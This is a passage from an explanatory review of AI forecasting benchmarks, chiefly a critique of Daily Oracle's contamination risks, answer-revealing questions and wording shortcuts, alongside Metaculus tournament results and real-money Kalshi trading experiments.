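| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No (p = 0.935) |

The professionals have won every round, but since the spring their lead has been too small to distinguish from chance. The spring result's 95% interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, rules out a gap like those of early 2025, which makes it better evidence of a near-tie than a high p-value alone. The further gain in the summer could easily be due to chance.

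The tie is between teams. In the summer, four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so the tie depends on selecting good bots.

Because bot makers may update their entries during a season, the scores show how well the best available systems perform, not how a fixed model performs as it ages. Some of the progress comes from what developers build around the model, as it did for Halawi and colleagues. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which run a search and then answer a standard prompt. The best of them came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but by spring 2026 the best came 18th out of 173, behind more elaborate systems.

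Two of Wilson's side experiments are relevant to Daily Oracle's design. One compared eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and in every pair the bot that reasoned more did better. Daily Oracle required its models to reply with only an option, so its scores may understate what they could do. The other experiment gave DeepSeek-R1 eleven search setups. The usual news search scored higher than no research, but the difference was within the margin of error, so retrieval doesn't always produce the large gain it gave GPT-4 in 2024.

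### Betting against real money

Metaculus forecasters don't stake money on their answers, but traders on Kalshi, an American exchange, do. They trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a live test that uses Kalshi events and adds 20 a day. A search agent gathers news on each event, and every model receives the same articles and current prices, then gives a probability for each possible outcome. Because the models all have the same information, differences in score reflect how they use it, not how well they search.

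The published results cover 23 models and 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, 76% of them in sports. GPT-5 was the best of the five models that the paper highlights, with a Brier score of 0.184, about level with the market's 0.187. Since the models could see the market prices, some of their accuracy may come from copying them, as on ForecastBench. Several leading models did better than the market well ahead of an event, but the market overtook them as the event approached because traders reacted faster to news. Yang and colleagues left out forecasts from the last three hours, when fresh information matters more than judgment.

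They also simulated betting a dollar on each contract, choosing the side that looked underpriced given the model's forecast. GPT-5's bets returned about 94 cents per dollar, and the other four models' bets returned less. A forecaster can match the market's accuracy and still lose money this way, because to make a profit its forecasts must be better than the market price by more than the cost of trading.

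*Prediction Arena* (2026) gave each of six models a Kalshi account with $10,000 in real money. The models traded from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and nobody was allowed to override their decisions. All six lost between 16% and 31%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 trades and lost 25.9%, while a test version of xAI's Grok 4.20 made 424 and lost 20.0%. A later group of four models had traded simulated money for only three days, too short a period for their results to mean much.

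These losses are weaker evidence about forecasting than they look. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which studies how to turn a model's probabilities into trades, treats forecasting and trading as separate skills. A model with sound probabilities can still lose by betting too much or too often, and the exchange frequently rejected orders because nobody would trade at the model's price. Eight weeks is also a short time to tell skill from luck. Still, the result counts against any claim that early-2026 models could reliably beat a market on their own.

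A market mainly gives a forecasting test a probability to beat, fixed before the outcome. Without one, it is hard to know whether a score is good. Halawi et al.'s system had a Brier score of 0.074 on health questions and 0.175 on sports, while the crowd scored 0.063 and 0.171. The system did better on health because those questions were easier, and it was slightly closer to the crowd on sports.

Daily Oracle's questions come with an answer but no such probability. If each had a market price from the day before the article appeared, Dai and colleagues could check whether the questions themselves had become harder. Traders in 2024 knew the news of 2024, so a fall in the market's accuracy would suggest harder questions. If the market's accuracy held steady, the models' outdated knowledge would be the more likely explanation for their decline. Few of the questions could have had a useful price,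 though. One asks which player would go on the injured list before the New York Mets' game on 29 May 2024, which would probably have attracted little trading.

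## Is Daily Oracle free of contamination, and how was it received?

The claim that Daily Oracle can never go stale rests on the fact that a model cannot have trained on text written after its training ended. If a question comes from tomorrow's news, and only that news contains the answer, no model that exists today can have seen the answer. There will always be more news from which to generate such questions.

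The argument works for questions that resolve after a model's release, but most of the published results come from questions that resolved earlier. The questions run from January 2020 to December 2024, and the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Dai and colleagues tested dates from June 2024, when nine-tenths of that period had passed. They acknowledge this and describe the earlier questions as a test of what a model knows about past events. Yet they criticise another benchmark, TLB-forecast, whose questions cover events in the Middle East from 2015 to 2022, because models may have seen some of the answers in training, which "compromises the dataset's effectiveness as a forecasting benchmark". The same objection applies to most of Daily Oracle if anyone reads its scores as a measure of forecasting.

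Later models can also train on a question and its article once they are online, so a fair comparison between an old model and a new one has to use questions that resolved after both models came out. Telling the newer model to ignore what it knows doesn't make the comparison fair. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026), a review of the evidence by Metaculus, cites *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a paper that found a 52% gap in Brier score when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcomes.

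### What the dates guarantee

A knowledge cutoff is a weaker guarantee against contamination than a release date. Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable, and Paleka and colleagues point out that a cutoff may cover only the main body of training data. Data that the developer collects later, such as users' ratings of answers, can contain newer facts. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when President Biden met Xi Jinping that year, it did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a good guess, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. Conversely, Öncel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the knowledge of deployed models often stops before their stated cutoff.

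A model's weights normally don't change after release, so its training can't have covered later events. However, its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation, can mention them. The version of GPT-4 in Daily Oracle had a cutoff of April 2023 and was released in November 2023, so it is unclear whether it learned about events in the seven months between.

Even a faint memory of an outcome can inflate a model's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leakage as moving a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the truth, which multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)². Suppose a model without leakage would give 40% to an event that happened, and leakage with w = 0.5 raises that forecast to 70%. The squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the reduction that perfect recall would give. Daily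 Oracle counts only right and wrong answers, so the same shift turns a wrong answer into a right one.

An obvious check for contamination is to compare a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Öncel and colleagues list these averages for the models Dai and colleagues tested, and all five with known cutoffs did worse after them on both types of question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 78% to 59% on true/false questions. But Zhang and Stadie show that you can't tell from such a gap how much a model has memorised. Models legitimately know more about the period around their cutoff, so they should do better on questions from that period even if they have never seen an answer. When Zhang and Stadie looked at five leading models using only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, four still did significantly better on the earlier questions.

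Daily Oracle's open-book setting runs BM25 over stored news, so it avoids the main leaks of a live web search, but it depends on the archive's dates being correct. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) used the same archive, Common Crawl News, and found articles with self-declared dates ranging from 1995 to 2029, so it instead used the time the crawler collected each page.

Late reporting can also leak answers. If CNN covers an event on Monday and Forbes on Tuesday, a question made from the Forbes article resolves on Tuesday, and the search may return CNN's report, which contains the answer. Daily Oracle leaves a day between the last article a model may see and the resolution date, while *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025), which also generates questions from news, leaves a month.

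### Questions that give away the answer

In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) name measurement as one of the field's central limitations. Daily Oracle's biggest measurement problem is probably its questions.

The pipeline's filter is supposed to remove any question that someone could have answered with certainty before the article appeared. Dai and colleagues checked the filter by asking four people to grade 60 questions on the same seven principles. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa averaged 0.26, and it was 0.02 on whether a question was unanswerable before publication.

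The low kappa means that the human check provides little assurance on the principle that matters most for a forecasting benchmark. Most questions could still pass the test, because kappa can be low when nearly every question gets the same grade. Chance alone then produces a lot of agreement. On the final decision to keep or reject a question, the language model and the human consensus differed for 15% of the sample.

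Some of the published Daily Oracle questions cover facts that were already known or hint at their own answers. One asks how many American states the total solar eclipse of 8 April 2024 will cross, which astronomers had worked out years earlier. Another asks whether the key prosecution witness in the New York hush money trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen". The wording suggests the correct answer, no, because it makes sense only if everyone expects Cohen. A third asks for the starting price range of a Google phone. The three wrong options each span exactly $50, while the correct one, $499 to $559, spans $60, so a reader who knows nothing about phones could pick it as the odd one out.

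Paleka and colleagues make the most detailed criticism of Daily Oracle. News outlets report that schools are closing in Nevada this week, but hardly ever that schools in Washington are staying open, so a pipeline that generates questions from articles produces ones that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. One question asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, and the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they call this judgment inherently subjective.

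A sensible forecaster would get a question like this wrong, because they would put the chance of a body in that particular trash can close to zero. Someone who knew that the questions came from news articles would say yes, reasoning that a question wouldn't name the block unless something had happened there. Writing one yes question and one no question for each article stops a model from doing well by always answering yes, but it doesn't make the questions any more natural.

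The pipeline also misses questions that people would have asked. If a company closes early in 2025, few articles later that year will mention it. Someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked a forecaster about the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2025 (the answer is zero), but a pipeline that generates questions from news articles is unlikely to produce that question.

Paleka and colleagues tested how well Daily Oracle's answers can be guessed from the wording of the questions alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on Daily Oracle questions and tested it on later ones, with no articles or other information about the events. Their appendix reports accuracy of up to 80% on four-option questions, where chance is 25%, but their main text reports over 80% on yes/no questions, where chance is 50%. The appendix is probably more reliable because it describes the method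 in more detail, but either result is far above chance.

The true baseline for the four-option questions may be somewhat above 25%. Öncel and colleagues found that the correct answers are unevenly spread over the options, so a trained classifier can learn which letter to favour. This probably explains at most part of the result. No large model in Dai and colleagues' tests reached an average of 80% on multiple-choice questions in any year, even in years well before its cutoff. The highest average was 77.67%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2021.

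Still, those models had not been trained on thousands of Daily Oracle questions, so they could use only the more obvious clues. The 80% shows how much the wording reveals after such training, and the tested models probably picked up less.

Paleka and colleagues then rebuilt the pipeline with a newer question writer, DeepSeek-V3, and better prompts. The classifier's accuracy on four-option questions fell to 55%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the changes removed a good part of the problem but much of it remained. On yes/no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, the classifier scored 55% and 59%, not much above the 50% expected from guessing.

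Dai and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They say that news articles cover events that occurred and leave out those that never did, and that an outdated LLM writing the questions could bias both the questions and the wrong options. They also suggest that models beat chance by more on multiple-choice questions partly because the wrong options an LLM invents may be less likely than the correct answer. But the final version of their paper doesn't discuss the classifier result, which appeared shortly before it, and they don't seem to have replied since.

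### What shortcuts would distort

Suppose a share s of the questions give away their answers, and a model gets all of those right and a share a of the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)a. If s is 40% and a is 50%, the model scores 70%, which makes it look much better at forecasting than it is.

If the share of questions with shortcuts stays constant, the shortcuts can't create a decline in accuracy, but they can hide part of one. For example, a model scores 70% if it correctly answers all the questions with shortcuts, which are 40% of the total, and half of the rest. If its accuracy on the rest drops from 50% to 40%, its overall score drops only to 64%. But if the share of questions with shortcuts falls to 30% and the model's accuracy on each kind of question stays the same, its score falls from 70% to 65%. On a graph this would look just like a model going out of date.

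Shortcuts distort rankings only if some models exploit them better than others. Paleka and colleagues warn that this could happen, though they accept that comparisons between models may still be valid. The risk grows as developers train models on material similar to Daily Oracle's. Chandak and colleagues have released a training set of 52,183 questions generated from news between June 2023 and April 2025. Its sources include CNN and Forbes, two of Daily Oracle's five outlets. A model trained on it would have practised this kind of question and seen some of the events Daily Oracle covers.

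### Outdated models or changing questions?

The multiple-choice decline halved after the pipeline switched to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o in October 2024. This is the clearest sign that the questions can affect the trend.

Before then, the same models wrote all the questions with the same prompts, and Dai and colleagues report that the mix of topics stayed fairly stable. Both points count in their favour, but the question-writing models' training data did not cover all five years equally well. GPT-3.5, which graded every question up to September 2024, has a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. The performance of all eight tested models declined faster from that date too, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the makeup of training data. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 graded questions differently when its training data covered the outcomes, since the grading involved judging whether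 an answer was obvious or already public. It's hard to say which way this would push the scores, and the matching dates may be a coincidence. Breaking down the DeBERTa classifier's accuracy by year would show whether later questions gave away less about their answers.

The same doubt applies to the decline in the gold-article setting, which Dai and colleagues attribute to outdated internal representations. A model that scores 90% with the article still misses one question in ten, and some of those questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer recorded. If such faults became more common over time, the score would fall even if the model read just as well. The articles may also have grown longer, which would make the reading test harder. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that documents in three large collections of web text grew longer over the years. A good way to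 find out would be to give people the articles and questions and see whether they also do worse on the later ones, which would mean the material is at fault.

Evidence from outside Daily Oracle also points to ageing. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* reports that models do gradually worse as the time between their training data and the test data grows, and that they lose more on newer data than on older data. Zhang and Stadie also found that their models did worse on later questions relative to the human crowd, a comparison that should allow for difficulty. But the gaps shrank together when they compared all five models over a common period, so the choice of questions may have affected that result too.

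Öncel and colleagues' experiment is more useful here because it compares two versions of a model on the same questions, so any flaws in the questions affect both. On a scale from 0 to 1, continued training on newer text raised scores by an average of 0.043 on questions from after the cutoff and 0.027 on earlier ones. The updated models' lead over the originals also grew steadily as the questions became more recent. Changes in the questions can't easily explain that, so at least some of the decline comes from the models, though the extra gain on newer questions is small.

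They also tried questions made from pages published after the last of the new training text, so the models could not have memorized the reported events. Five of the six models still improved, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. Dai and colleagues would predict such a gain from fresher representations, but newer background knowledge, such as who now holds which office, would also produce it. The gain is also almost the same as on the old questions, so it may only show that more training on good text helps in general.

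The models probably do go out of date, then, but Daily Oracle's figures are a poor guide to how fast.

### Use, repair and replacement

Daily Oracle appeared at ICML in 2025. Paleka and colleagues presented their criticism in 2026 at ICLR, a conference of similar standing. Later authors have taken different things from the benchmark.

Some cite Daily Oracle for the decline it reports. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* advises people who build forecasting bots to use a recently released model, and cites Daily Oracle as "moderate" evidence. It repeats the headline declines without explaining that they are relative, and its entry on Daily Oracle doesn't mention shortcuts, although it cites Paleka and colleagues elsewhere as a warning about backtests. The advice is still sound, because the choice of model mattered more than anything else in Metaculus's early tournaments. Öncel and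 colleagues went further and used Daily Oracle as their main test of whether models had learned new facts, though they list their reliance on a single benchmark as a limitation. *OKBench* (2025), which automatically generates tests of current knowledge, describes Daily Oracle as related work with a different purpose, since Daily Oracle doesn't focus on whether models can look up facts after the event.

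Others still generate questions from news but have tried to improve them. Chandak and colleagues, who include two of the four people who wrote the critique, object that Daily Oracle defines the possible outcomes in advance. They ask for short free-text answers instead, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister, so the question generator doesn't have to invent wrong options and the model can't answer by eliminating them. The model also gives a probability for its answer, and a variant of the Brier score rewards both correctness and calibration.

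Their filtering is much stricter than Daily Oracle's, keeping 7% of the original questions compared with about 70%. One LLM wrote 745,000 questions from about 248,000 articles, and a second LLM rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. After the best remaining question was chosen for each article, over 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer word for word, even though the prompt had told the first LLM to avoid this. These questions include a paragraph of background, so the answer can slip in more easily than in Daily Oracle's single sentences. The second LLM rewrote or dropped most of the questions that gave away the answer, and a simple text search caught the rest.

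When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned shortcuts. Training on the same number of questions with the leaks removed improved its forecasting, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more. However, the questions come only from news, so they are still biased towards things that happened, and the researchers admit that late reporting makes some of them easier than they should be.

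*FutureSim* (2026), which replays past events to test AI agents, uses the same method but is even stricter. It kept 330 questions from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles published in early 2026, while Daily Oracle got 31,510 from roughly 11,000 articles. This strictness leaves too few questions to track accuracy month by month over five years, as Daily Oracle was built to do.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that automatically writes questions and searches for their answers. One question is whether the US Department of Transportation will list certain road-safety grants on its website between October and December 2025. Finding the answer afterwards is harder than copying it from an article. Depending on the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 either recognised that it couldn't check or found archived copies of the page. Larger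 models consistently beat smaller ones from the same family on the system's questions, and the newest models did best. This suggests scores on the questions reflect ability, although more capable models might also be better at spotting shortcuts.
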